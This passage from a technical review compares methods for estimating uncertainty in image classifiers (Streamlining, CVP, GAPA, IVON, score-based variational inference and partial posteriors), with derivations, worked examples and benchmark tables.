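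Streamlining and CVP carry only variances through a transformer because storing the covariances would take too much memory. A ViT-Base layer with 196 tokens of 768 features each has 150,528 activations. The covariances between features within each token would take 116 million numbers, and those between all the activations would take about 23 billion.

### Activation functions

When a Gaussian input passes through a nonlinear activation function g, the output is no longer Gaussian. Streamlining replaces g with its tangent at the input mean m, a step known as the delta method. Under this approximation, the output has mean g(m) and variance g′(m)² v, where v is the input variance and g′ is the slope of g.

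The delta method works when the input varies so little that the activation function is nearly straight over that range, but it fails near a bend. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. For a pre-activation with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the slope at the mean is zero, so the delta method gives an output of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. But the pre-activation is positive about 16% of the time, and the output is then positive too.

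CVP uses the mean and variance that the output would have if the input were exactly Gaussian. For ReLU, with s = √v,

mean = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

variance = v Φ(m/s) + mean × (m − mean)

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. For the same pre-activation, these formulas give a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Similar formulas exist for GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that most vision transformers use. At m = 0 and v = 1, the average GELU output is 0.28, while the delta method gives 0.

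Using more exact formulas doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* compared the delta method with moment matching, the approach CVP takes to activations, in small fully connected networks. The delta method had the better log-likelihood on all four image datasets, for example 0.435 against 0.463 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). But on one set of medical scans its ECE was worse, at 0.127 against 0.023 for moment matching. These networks had only three layers of weights and no normalization layers, so errors had few layers in which to build up.

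### Residual connections and attention

A residual connection adds a block's output h(x) to its input x. Both methods add the variances of x and h(x) as if the two were independent, but the block computes h(x) from x. If h(x) = 0.5x and x has a variance of 1, the sum is 1.5x and has a variance of 2.25, but adding the variances gives 1.25. If h(x) = −0.5x, the true variance is 0.25, but adding the variances still gives 1.25. The 2025 paper calls the independence assumption "potentially harmful". An exact rule exists when the block is a single linear layer, but transformer blocks are more complicated.

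Attention computes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The weights depend on products of queries and keys, which both come from the same uncertain input. Streamlining and CVP compute the weights from the means alone and treat them as fixed. If token t gives weight a_ts to token s, the variance of its output is Σ_s a²_ts Var(v_s), where v_s is one entry of token s's value vector.

In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) also derived a rule that includes uncertainty in the attention weights. They found that the variances could grow quickly with depth, because each layer multiplies them again, and they chose fixed attention weights for their method.

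Like activation sampling with separate noise for each token, the attention rule leaves out the errors that tokens share through one weight matrix, so it makes the variance of an average over similar tokens far too small. The combined effect of all these approximation errors is hard to predict, because some make the variance too small and others make it too large.

### Normalization

LayerNorm, the usual normalization layer in a vision transformer, processes one token at a time. It subtracts the average of the token's features, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes the layer nonlinear, because the standard deviation depends on the uncertain features.

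Streamlining computes the standard deviation from the mean activations and treats it as a constant. But uncertainty in the features makes them more spread out on average than their means are. CVP therefore uses the expected value of the squared standard deviation. For D features with average variance v̄, this is

E[s²] = s²(m) + (1 − 1/D) v̄

If the means of a token's 768 features have a variance of 1 and each feature has an uncertainty variance of 1, the expected variance across the features is almost exactly 2. CVP divides by √2 and Streamlining by 1, so Streamlining's output means are about 1.4 times as large and its output variances twice as large.

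Wieczorek and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic activations against averages over 4,000 samples. CVP's means and variances stayed close to the sampled ones. Streamlining overestimated both the variances and the size of the means, and its errors grew with the input variance. CVP was also more accurate than streamlining on activations from trained transformers. This test compares one layer at a time, so it doesn't measure how errors change across a whole network.

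### From uncertain logits to probabilities

The last step must average the softmax over the Gaussian distribution of the logits. CVP can do this by drawing a few hundred sets of logits, which takes very little compute because the network doesn't run again. Streamlining uses an approximation that needs no draws. One common version divides each mean logit z_c by √(1 + πv_c/8), where v_c is the logit's variance, and then applies the softmax.

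For example, if two classes have mean logits of 3 and 0 with no variance, the first class gets a probability of 0.95. If its logit has a variance of 4, the formula reduces the logit to 1.87 and the probability to 0.87. A larger variance moves the probability closer to 0.5.

### Why Streamlining ranks images like the mean network

In Streamlining, the mean activations in every layer and the mean logits are identical to those of a network whose weights are set to their means. This is because a linear layer multiplies the mean input by the mean weights, the delta method applies the activation function to the mean, and the attention and normalization rules also compute mean outputs from means alone. Only the variances add new information, and they don't affect the prediction until the final softmax.

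Streamlining also multiplies the predicted variance by a single number fitted on validation data. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* compared it with sampling, using 50 weight samples, on a ViT-Base with uncertain weights in parts of the last two blocks. With a variational posterior over the attention layers, streamlining had a negative log-likelihood of 0.468 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.641 for sampling, and an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.070. With a Laplace posterior, sampling had a slightly lower negative log-likelihood (0.444 versus 0.456). The paper describes a fitted scale only for streamlining, so the extra fitting may explain part of streamlining's advantage over sampling.

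Wieczorek and colleagues gave the mean network a comparable advantage by applying temperature scaling fitted on the same data. Streamlining then showed no benefit on ViT-Base, where its ECE was 3.01%, compared with 2.80% for the rescaled mean network, and its AURC was no better.

They attribute the poor ranking to using one scale for all images, which preserves their order. This is only part of the explanation, because each image also has its own variances, which could move an uncertain image down the ranking even if the means stay the same. On a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Streamlining raised coverage at 0.5% risk from 16.8% to 19.9%. In most of the other tests, the variances changed the order too little, or in the wrong places, to help.

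CVP's mean activations differ from those of the mean network because its activation and normalization rules use the variance to compute the mean. For example, a unit that is probably off but might be on sends a small signal to the next layer, and a token with very uncertain features comes out of LayerNorm with smaller values. These differences build up from layer to layer and can change the predicted class as well as the confidence.

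### Calibration inside the network

CVP multiplies the variance by a learned factor α before each activation function and normalization layer, and again at the logits. Each factor applies to every activation at that point. CVP fits all the factors together by minimizing negative log-likelihood on held-out images, keeping the network's weights fixed. Wieczorek and colleagues used ten passes over the held-out data, which takes far less computation than training.

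Unlike temperature scaling, a factor in the middle of a network can improve the ranking of images, because changing the variance there changes the means computed by later layers by an amount that differs from image to image. But each factor applies to all the activations at its layer, so it can correct only the average error. If attention makes the variance 100 times too small for an image of uniform skin and 5 times too small for a detailed one, a single factor cannot correct both.

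The fitted factors are sometimes extreme. At the logits, the factor was above 100 for one model that answers questions about pairs of photographs and below 0.1 for another question-answering model. Factors in different layers can partly compensate for one another, so these values don't measure the error at the logits alone. Still, a variance that needs rescaling by a factor of 100 isn't a direct estimate of what the weight posterior implies, so it is safer to treat CVP's output as a fitted confidence score derived from the posterior.

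Wieczorek and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and averaged the results over six benchmarks, three for image classification and three for questions about images. Coverage at 0.5% risk was 19.1% for the full method. It fell to 16.3% with Streamlining's normalization rule, to 17.4% with the delta method, and to 16.6% with a single factor at the output instead of one per layer. Adding the per-layer factors to Streamlining raised its coverage only from 15.4% to 15.6%, so the factors help little when the variances can't affect the means. The full method's own normalization rule made ECE slightly worse (2.19%, against 2.06% without it).

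### Results for ResNet-50 and ViT-Base

The posteriors in these tests were diagonal Gaussians from IVON, an optimizer that learns a variance for each weight during training. The table gives averages over five training runs for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ten for ViT-Base on CIFAR-100. Time is relative to one pass with sampled weights, and AURC is multiplied by 100.

| Model and method | Time | Accuracy | AURC | Coverage at 0.5% risk | NLL | ECE |
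|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, mean network | 1.0 | 77.2% | 6.26 | 7.1% | 0.89 | 3.48% |
| ResNet-50, mean network with temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 6.28 | 10.2% | 0.88 | 1.34% |
| ResNet-50, 2 samples | 2.0 | 76.4% | 6.69 | 9.6% | 0.91 | 1.18% |
| ResNet-50, 4 samples | 4.0 | 76.9% | 6.49 | 10.3% | 0.89 | 1.60% |
| ResNet-50, Streamlining | 2.6 | 77.2% | 6.28 | 10.1% | 0.88 | 1.43% |
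| ResNet-50, CVP | 2.9 | 77.5% | 6.18 | 10.8% | 0.86 | 1.40% |
| ViT-Base, mean network | 0.9 | 87.2% | 2.42 | 39.2% | 0.49 | 4.64% |
| ViT-Base, mean network with temperature scaling | 0.9 | 87.2% | 2.46 | 37.4% | 0.47 | 2.80% |
| ViT-Base, 2 samples | 2.0 | 87.0% | 2.47 | 43.4% | 0.49 | 2.69% |
| ViT-Base, 4 samples | 4.0 | 87.5% | 2.32 | 44.9% | 0.46 | 1.99% |
| ViT-Base, Streamlining | 2.3 | 87.2% | 2.48 | 36.7% | 0.48 | 3.01% |
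| ViT-Base, CVP | 2.6 | 88.1% | 2.16 | 45.1% | 0.42 | 1.91% |

On ViT-Base, CVP had a clearly better AURC (2.16) than four samples (2.32) or the mean network (2.42), with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. At a 0.5% error rate, it would let a system answer about 59 more of every 1,000 images than the mean network would. Its coverage at that error rate was practically the same as with four samples, but it took about two-thirds of the time.

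CVP's gain on ResNet-50 is small. It raised coverage at 0.5% risk from 7.1% to 10.8%, but temperature scaling alone raised it to 10.2%, and both figures have a standard error of 0.5 points. At 1% risk, coverage was 23.8% with CVP and 23.7% with the mean network. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how images rank by confidence, because the top probability also depends on how the other classes compare.

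CVP took 2.6 times as long as one sampled pass on ViT-Base and 2.9 times as long on ResNet-50. A sampled pass on ViT-Base also includes drawing the weights, so compared with the mean network, CVP took nearly three times as long on both models. The image goes through the layers only once, but this single pass takes about as long as three ordinary passes. At the earlier figure of 4 milliseconds per draw for a ResNet-18, CVP would take about 12 milliseconds, well within a car camera's 33 milliseconds per frame.

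The published tables compare CVP only with sampling methods that use two or four samples, because Wieczorek and colleagues chose methods with similar running times. More samples might help, since in the 2025 tests of ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 the benefit leveled off at about 50. On CIFAR-100, the AURC was 2.47 with two samples and 2.32 with four. If the harm from finite sampling is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the AURC would approach roughly 2.17 with very many, practically the same as CVP's 2.16. Two points are too few for a reliable extrapolation, but the estimate suggests that CVP's main advantage over sampling is speed, since thirty samples would take more than ten times as long.

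On the questions about images, CVP ranked answers better than four samples but was often less well calibrated. With ViLT, an older and smaller model of this kind, coverage at 0.5% risk was 10.8% with CVP, 10.5% with four samples and 2.4% with the mean network. The ECE was 3.69% with CVP and 2.06% with four samples. CVP would benefit a system here that only refers its least certain cases, but the probabilities would need further correction if the system showed them to a user.

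Storing a variance with every weight and every activation roughly doubles the memory for a forward pass. For the 86 million weights of ViT-Base, the means and variances together take about 0.7 GB at 32-bit precision, compared with roughly 10 GB for 30 stored networks. CVP also needs held-out images to fit its factors. The tests covered only posteriors from IVON, and Wieczorek and colleagues left detecting unfamiliar images to future work.

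If only the final classification layer is uncertain, the linear rule is exact and most of these approximations aren't needed. In the 2025 tests of ViT-Base with a Laplace posterior, single-pass prediction with only that layer uncertain took 3.78 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.73 for an ordinary pass and 189 for sampling. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 82.5%, compared with 88.0% when the attention layers in the last two blocks were uncertain. The two setups also fine-tuned different parts of the network, which probably explains most of the difference in accuracy.

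### Gaussian process activations

Streamlining and CVP need a posterior over the weights, but many hospitals and car makers start from a pretrained network that they don't want to retrain or change. Bergna and colleagues designed Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA) for such networks. GAPA leaves the weights fixed and adds uncertainty to the outputs of activation functions, based on how far the network's internal representation of a new image is from those of the training images.

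A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Once some of a function's values are known, it gives a mean and a variance for the value at any other input. The variance is small near the known points and grows with distance from them. GAPA applies this to a chosen layer as follows:

1. It runs the training images through the network once and stores the layer's pre-activations. It needs no labels.
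2. It groups the stored vectors into clusters and keeps the cluster centers.
3. For a new image, it finds the nearest centers to the image's own pre-activation vector, 50 of them by default.
4. It computes a variance for each unit from those neighbors.
5. It carries the variances through the remaining layers, using fixed weights and the delta method.

The variance of a unit at a new vector z is

k(z, z) − kᵀ (K + εI)⁻¹ k

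The function k measures similarity, which decreases with distance. The vector k holds the similarities between z and the neighbors, K holds the similarities among the neighbors, and ε is a small constant for numerical stability. With one neighbor at distance d and the scale and length set to 1, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−d²). The variance is 0 at the neighbor itself, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. GAPA sets the scale and length from simple statistics, such as the typical distance between training examples, instead of training them.

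Using only the nearest centers saves time and can't make this variance smaller than using all of them, because removing known points from a Gaussian process never reduces its uncertainty. That guarantee applies to the variance computed at one layer, but the approximations in later layers can still make the final uncertainty too low.

The mean stays the same because GAPA uses the original activation function as its prior guess, and the stored values match that guess exactly, so they leave it unchanged everywhere. The mean logits are therefore identical to the original network's logits. The probabilities do change, because GAPA divides each logit by a number that depends on its variance, as in the formula for uncertain logits. In principle, this could change the top class. If two classes have logits of 4 and 3.5 and only the first is uncertain, with a variance of 2, the formula reduces the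 4 to 2.99 and the second class wins. In the CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy was the same as the original network's to the reported precision.

GAPA's variance has a weaker Bayesian justification than the variance from weight-based methods. Its Gaussian process treats the activation function as unknown away from the stored points, although ReLU is known exactly there. The network's learned weights may be wrong for an unfamiliar image, but GAPA has no distribution over them. In effect, its variance measures distance from the training data. This should work well for unfamiliar images, but it can't identify a region where the network learned the wrong answer despite many training images, because new images there lie close to stored ones.

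### Where GAPA wins and loses

Bergna and colleagues tested this on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, as the unfamiliar images. They scored each image by its predictive entropy and measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. VaLLA, the strongest competitor, is a variational version of the linearized Laplace approximation. The times are for a full test run.

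| Network and method | AUROC | NLL | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, unmodified | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.76 s |
| ResNet-44, Laplace with Kronecker factors | 0.855 | 0.213 | 3.62 s |
| ResNet-44, VaLLA | 0.928 | 0.201 | 273 s |
| ResNet-44, GAPA | 0.931 | 0.230 | 2.85 s |
| ResNet-56, unmodified | 0.924 | 0.252 | 0.95 s |
| ResNet-56, Laplace with Kronecker factors | 0.917 | 0.193 | 4.13 s |
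| ResNet-56, VaLLA | 0.960 | 0.188 | 364 s |
| ResNet-56, GAPA | 0.953 | 0.230 | 3.30 s |

GAPA detected house numbers about as well as VaLLA in roughly a hundredth of the time, and took about ten seconds to set up. VaLLA was better on ResNet-56 and two smaller networks. The gap was largest on ResNet-20, where VaLLA scored 0.940 and GAPA 0.907.

GAPA did less well on log-likelihood for the familiar images. It improved on the unmodified network, but five of the seven Laplace methods did better on ResNet-44 and all seven did better on ResNet-56. Some of GAPA's improvement over the unmodified network may be a correction for general overconfidence. Temperature scaling could also provide that correction with one fitted number, but the comparison didn't include it.

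GAPA made calibration worse on MNIST, raising the network's ECE from 0.005 to 0.016 (an appendix table gives 0.049 for GAPA). The original network was already well calibrated, so any added uncertainty was likely to make it underconfident. But the AUROC for telling Fashion-MNIST images from digits rose from 0.919 to 0.963.

The choice of layer involves the same trade-off. In a four-layer network on MNIST, GAPA at the third layer gave an NLL of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.933. At the fourth layer, the AUROC rose to 0.951 but the NLL worsened to 0.117. Adding GAPA to more layers usually worsened the NLL further without improving detection much. A clinic that wants to catch images from the wrong scanner might accept a worse NLL, but it would need to recalibrate the probabilities before using them for diagnosis.

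GAPA's main practical drawback is the memory it needs to store activations. For a layer with 3,072 units, 100,000 cluster centers take about 1.2 GB at 32-bit precision. Using fewer centers saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. With GAPA at the fourth layer on MNIST, reducing the stored points from 55,000 to 5,000 lowered the AUROC from 0.953 to 0.913 and raised the NLL from 0.117 to 0.219. Those runs stored points that were far apart. Storing cluster centers instead gave good results with substantially fewer points.

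## Very large vision models

The tests so far mostly used networks with fewer than 100 million weights. ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, has about 305 million. A hospital would usually download such a model and fine-tune it on its own, much smaller image collection. An uncertainty method would then have to fit in memory, start from the downloaded weights and add little computation to fine-tuning.

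### What grows with size

A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so 305 million weights take 1.22 GB. The table gives the storage for different approximations to the posterior.

| Stored for ViT-L/32 | Numbers per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Means only (one network) | 1 | 1.22 GB |
| Means and variances | 2 | 2.44 GB |
| Means and Kronecker factors | about 4.5 | 5.4 GB |
| Five ensemble members | 5 | 6.1 GB |
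| SWAG with 20 stored deviations | 22 | 26.8 GB |
| Full covariance matrix | 305 million | 372 million GB |

Only the full covariance matrix, in the last row, is infeasible. It has an entry for every pair of weights, about 9.3 × 10¹⁶ in all. Storing each pair once would halve the memory, but that is still too much. Drawing weights also requires factoring the matrix, which takes roughly n³/3 operations for n weights. A graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations per second would take about 3,000 years.

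Kronecker factors still take a lot of memory in large transformers. Each block of ViT-L has a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or 4.2 million weights. The two factors for that layer have 1,024² and 4,096² entries, a total of 17.8 million. This is a tiny fraction of the layer's full covariance matrix, but about four times as much memory as the layer itself uses.

Training needs more memory than prediction. Training with AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. For ViT-L/32, these take 4.88 GB. Backpropagation also needs the activations of every layer, which take more memory as the batch size grows. During prediction, the program can discard a layer's activations once later layers no longer need them. Weight sampling during prediction takes 2.44 GB for the means and variances and up to 1.22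 GB for the current draw. An ensemble's members can train one after another, which limits peak training memory to that of one network but requires five training runs.

### How IVON learns variances during training

A diagonal Gaussian posterior is small enough to store, but training one in a large network used to lower accuracy or require too much computation. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) presented an optimizer, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), that avoids most of the extra computation. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients and uses it to set the step size. IVON replaces this average with a running estimate h of the curvature of the loss, and uses h both to set the step size and to compute the weight's variance.

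One training step works as follows:

1. The program draws w = m + σε for every weight, where m is the current mean and ε is a standard normal number.
2. It runs a batch through the sampled network and backpropagates once, which gives the gradient ĝ of the average loss.
3. It estimates the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(w − m)/σ².
4. It updates h, the running average of the curvature estimates, and g, the running average of the gradients.
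5. It moves the mean: m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and δ the weight decay.
6. It sets σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)), where λ is usually the number of training images.

The estimate in step 3 needs no second derivatives. Suppose the loss along one weight is ½c(w − w*)², so its curvature is c. The gradient at the draw is c(m − w*) + cσε, and multiplying it by (w − m)/σ² = ε/σ gives

ĥ = c(m − w*)ε/σ + cε²

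Since ε has mean 0 and variance 1, the first term averages to zero and the second to c. A single estimate is noisy. If the curvature is 3 and the mean is already at the minimum, a draw with ε = 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.75 and one with ε = 2 gives 12. IVON therefore moves h only a fraction ρ of the way toward each new estimate. Shen and colleagues suggest a ρ of about 0.00001, which averages over roughly 100,000 steps.

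Away from the minimum, ĥ can be negative, and a negative h + δ would make the variance in step 6 negative. IVON prevents this with an extra term in the update:

h ← h + ρ(ĥ − h) + ½ρ²(ĥ − h)²/(h + δ)

With x = ρ(ĥ − h)/(h + δ), the update multiplies h + δ by 1 + x + x²/2 = ½[(1 + x)² + 1], which is at least ½. One step can therefore at most halve h + δ, so h + δ stays positive even when the estimate ĥ is very negative.

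Step 6 resembles the diagonal Laplace approximation, in which more data and sharper curvature also mean a smaller variance. With 1.28 million training images and h + δ = 0.5, σ is 0.00125. If h + δ is 100 times smaller, σ is ten times larger. Unlike the Laplace approximation, IVON measures the curvature during training, at random points around the mean, so it needs no extra pass through the data afterwards. The noise also moves the mean toward regions where nearby networks perform well too.

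Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computational requirements as nearly identical to AdamW's. Their measurements support this for a small ResNet-20, which took 0.38 hours to train with either optimizer. An earlier method of the same kind, which squares each image's gradient separately, took 0.68 hours. But on the language model GPT-2, IVON took 23% longer than AdamW with 125 million weights and 19% longer with 355 million. The larger version used 27.7 GB of memory with IVON and 23.7 GB with AdamW, a difference equivalent to nearly three extra numbers per weight.

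The largest vision model in their experiments was ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights. They trained it from scratch on ImageNet.

| Training and prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean network | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

Compared with stochastic gradient descent, the stronger baseline here, IVON's mean network was slightly more accurate and about equally well calibrated, so the ECE improvement came from the 64 draws. In the single-pass tests, temperature scaling did at least as well on an IVON-trained ResNet-50 without sampling.

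IVON needs careful tuning. If the initial value of h is too small, the first draws are so noisy that training fails. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 reached 92.7% accuracy with an initial value of 0.5 and 86.7% with 0.01. With 0.001, it stayed at 9.9%, about chance level for ten classes. If λ is too large, the posterior is so narrow that sampling hardly changes the predictions. Shen and colleagues found that IVON doesn't work well with batch normalization. Vision transformers usually avoid this problem because they use LayerNorm.

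### IVON after 2024

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) made the main extension to larger vision models in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*. They fine-tuned models that answer questions about images, the largest being BEiT-3 large, a transformer for images and text. For ordinary questions, the models choose among 3,129 fixed answers, so they are classifiers that take a question as well as an image. In a second task, the models classify a sentence about a pair of photographs as true or false. The table shows the results for BEiT-3 large.

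| Training and prediction | Passes | ECE, questions | Coverage at 1% risk, questions | ECE, photo pairs | Coverage at 1% risk, photo pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 3.9% | 32.2% | 4.1% | 41.1% |
| AdamW with Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 1.8% | 34.5% | 1.7% | 44.7% |
| Ensemble of three AdamW networks | 3 | 2.0% | 37.0% | – | – |
| IVON, mean network | 1 | 3.5% | 35.4% | 6.2% | 31.1% |
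| IVON, 64 draws | 64 | 1.8% | 37.1% | 2.9% | 49.2% |

IVON with 64 draws had the highest coverage on both tasks, with accuracy about the same as AdamW's or slightly better. On the ordinary questions, the ensemble did nearly as well with only 3 passes per answer, but it required three training runs. The mean network beat AdamW on the questions but lost ten points of coverage on the photo pairs, so it isn't a safe substitute for sampling.

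Part of IVON's advantage comes from the confidence score. For the 64-draw coverage figures, this score is the average probability of the answer across draws minus its standard deviation. With the average alone, coverage at 1% risk falls only to 36.0% and 48.2%. The score has more effect at 0.5% risk, where using the average alone lowers coverage on the photo pairs from 32.9% to 27.6%, compared with 33.2% for dropout.

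A single draw per training step seems to be enough in practice. Wieczorek and colleagues used one draw in all the IVON training for their 2026 work on single-pass prediction, and chose the settings that gave the best AURC on validation data. Outside vision, *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) applies IVON to questions about sound recordings. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) develops a version for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. That would matter to a hospital that wants to share a model without exposing its patients' data, but it doesn't add evidence about larger vision models.

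### Matching slopes with 305 million weights

IVON minimizes the usual divergence from q to the posterior, which tends to make q too narrow. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, fits q by matching scores instead. The score of a distribution is the slope of its log density with respect to each weight. By Bayes' rule, the posterior's score is

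∇ log p(w|D) = ∇ log p(D|w) + ∇ log p(w)

The unknown constant p(D) doesn't depend on w, so it drops out of the posterior's score, which can be computed directly from backpropagation and the slope of the prior. If q is a diagonal Gaussian, its score for one weight is −(w − μ)/σ². If q's score equals the posterior's everywhere, the two distributions are the same.

In each round, the program draws weights from the current q and computes the posterior's score there, estimated from a batch of images. It then adjusts μ and σ so that q's score at the drawn weights moves toward a compromise between this estimate, ŝ, and the score that q had before, s_old:

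(ŝ + α s_old)/(1 + α)

The factor α rises from 0 to nearly 1 during training, so later rounds change q in smaller steps. Suppose q has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the true posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. At the draw w = 1, q's score is −1 and the posterior's is −4. The target for q's score is −4 in the first round and about −2.5 near the end of training. Either a smaller σ or a lower μ would bring q's score closer to the target. Telling which change is right requires draws at other values of w.

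The draw stays fixed while μ and σ change, so the program doesn't have to backpropagate through the sampling step. Kim proves that the method converges if each round finds the exact minimum and the family of distributions is flexible enough to match every compromise. A diagonal Gaussian generally isn't flexible enough for a deep network, and Kim acknowledges that the assumptions may fail in practice. Score matching can also help cover several separate peaks of the posterior, but a single Gaussian has only one.

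For the large-scale test, Kim fine-tuned ResNet-101, with 43 million weights, and ViT-L/32 on photographs of pets, flowers, aircraft and textures. The prior was a Gaussian centered on the pretrained weights instead of zero, so a weight that the new images don't constrain stays close to its pretrained value. Kim used half of the official training images for training and the other half for validation.

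Four older score-based methods failed at this size. Two, Gaussian score matching and Batch and Match, have exact update formulas for Gaussians but broke down numerically. The other two, Fisher and Score, differentiate through the network twice and ran out of memory. The methods that ran were standard variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics adds noise to the training steps so that the visited weights approximate draws from the posterior. The next table compares the new method with two of these four methods.

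| Images and network | Error: plain network | Error: standard variational | Error: score-based | ECE: standard variational | ECE: dropout | ECE: score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet-101 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.080 | 0.096 | 0.044 |
| Pets, ViT-L/32 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Flowers, ResNet-101 | 15.0% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.042 |
| Flowers, ViT-L/32 | 12.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 0.158 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
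| Aircraft, ResNet-101 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 44.2% | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Aircraft, ViT-L/32 | 54.3% | 53.0% | 52.3% | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| Textures, ResNet-101 | 38.2% | 35.0% | 34.5% | 0.352 | 0.387 | 0.112 |
| Textures, ViT-L/32 | 34.1% | 32.8% | 32.5% | 0.190 | 0.168 | 0.090 |

The score-based method had the lowest average error and the lowest ECE in all eight cases, including against the two methods left out of the table, though several differences in error are smaller than the variation between runs. Dropout had a better negative log-likelihood in two cases, aircraft with ViT-L/32 and textures with ResNet-101. Kim's version of ECE uses the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one, so these values can't be compared with ECE figures from other papers.

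Kim doesn't report ECE or log-likelihood for the most important baseline, the plain fine-tuned network, with or without temperature scaling. The results therefore rank the Bayesian methods against one another but don't show that any of them beats a plain network with one fitted temperature. Kim also omits IVON and doesn't measure selective prediction.

On ViT-L/32, a training iteration took 0.43 seconds, compared with 0.30 for standard variational inference and 0.20 for plain training. Kim also reports 2.30 GB of graphics memory, against 6.85 GB for standard variational inference. Those figures can't be the total for 32-bit training, since the old and new versions of q, each with a mean and a variance for every weight, would take 4.88 GB by themselves.

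### Making only part of the model uncertain

A program can also keep most of the network fixed and put a posterior over a small part. This makes richer posteriors practical, as the table shows for ViT-L.

| Uncertain part | Uncertain weights | Memory for variances | Memory for a full covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, 2 classes | 2,048 | 8 KB | 17 MB |
| Last layer, 1,000 classes | 1.02 million | 4.1 MB | 4.2 TB |
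| Scales and shifts of all 49 normalization layers | 100,352 | 0.4 MB | 40 GB |
| Rank-8 adapters on two matrices per block | 786,432 | 3.1 MB | 2.5 TB |
| A chosen subset of 20,000 weights | 20,000 | 80 KB | 1.6 GB |

A clinic with a two-class problem could store every correlation between the weights of its model's last layer, but it would lose uncertainty estimates for all earlier layers.

If two images produce identical activations at the input of the first uncertain layer, every sampled network gives them the same class probabilities. No posterior over the later layers can distinguish them, however accurate it is. For example, a backbone trained on web photographs might discard the fine texture that separates a rare melanoma from a common mole, and map both to the features (3, 1). If the last layer's weights for one class have variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the variance of the logit is 9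 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.13 for both images, so the classifier is no more uncertain about the melanoma than about the mole.

A last-layer posterior can still raise the uncertainty when an unfamiliar image produces unusual features, but not when the backbone maps it to ordinary features. Moving the first uncertain layer closer to the input reduces this problem, but each kind of partial posterior has its own gaps.

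Normalization layers occur throughout the network, so a posterior over their scales and shifts can respond to differences that later layers would erase. But as in node-based networks, a scale can only strengthen or weaken an existing feature. If no feature represents the border of a lesion, the sampled networks may all give the same wrong answer. The experiments on ViT-L/32 and BEiT-3 large did not test a posterior over the normalization layers alone.

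Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a trainable product BA to a frozen weight matrix W. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and rank 8, A and B together have 16,384 weights, 1.6% as many as W. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) used IVON to learn a Gaussian over A and B in language models. In each sampled network, a rank-8 adapter responds to only eight combinations of the layer's 1,024 inputs. If the pretrained matrix does not respond to a relevant pattern and the fine-tuning images never contained it, nothing in fine-tuning would specifically make the sampled adapters respond to it.

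Other adapters sit after the encoders and transform only their final features. *BayesAdapter: enhanced uncertainty estimation in CLIP few-shot adaptation* (2024) learns a distribution over the parameters of such an adapter for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. (It shares only its name with the *BayesAdapter* of Deng and colleagues.) The paper also compares existing CLIP adapters and finds that the more accurate ones don't always give better uncertainty estimates, so choosing an adapter by accuracy alone could mean choosing one that is bad at flagging mistakes. Because the encoders stay frozen, a feature-level adapter has the same limitation as a last-layer posterior.

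When the posterior covers only a chosen subset of the weights, the result depends on the selection rule. A rule that keeps the weights with the most influence on the outputs for the training images will tend to leave out filters that those images rarely activate. An unfamiliar image may activate those filters, whose weights the posterior holds fixed as if they were certain. Choosing the weights with the largest estimated variances avoids this mistake, but requires first estimating every weight's variance.

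### Adding uncertainty to CLIP after training

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each ends in a projection matrix that maps its features into a shared space. To classify a photograph without further training, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length 1.

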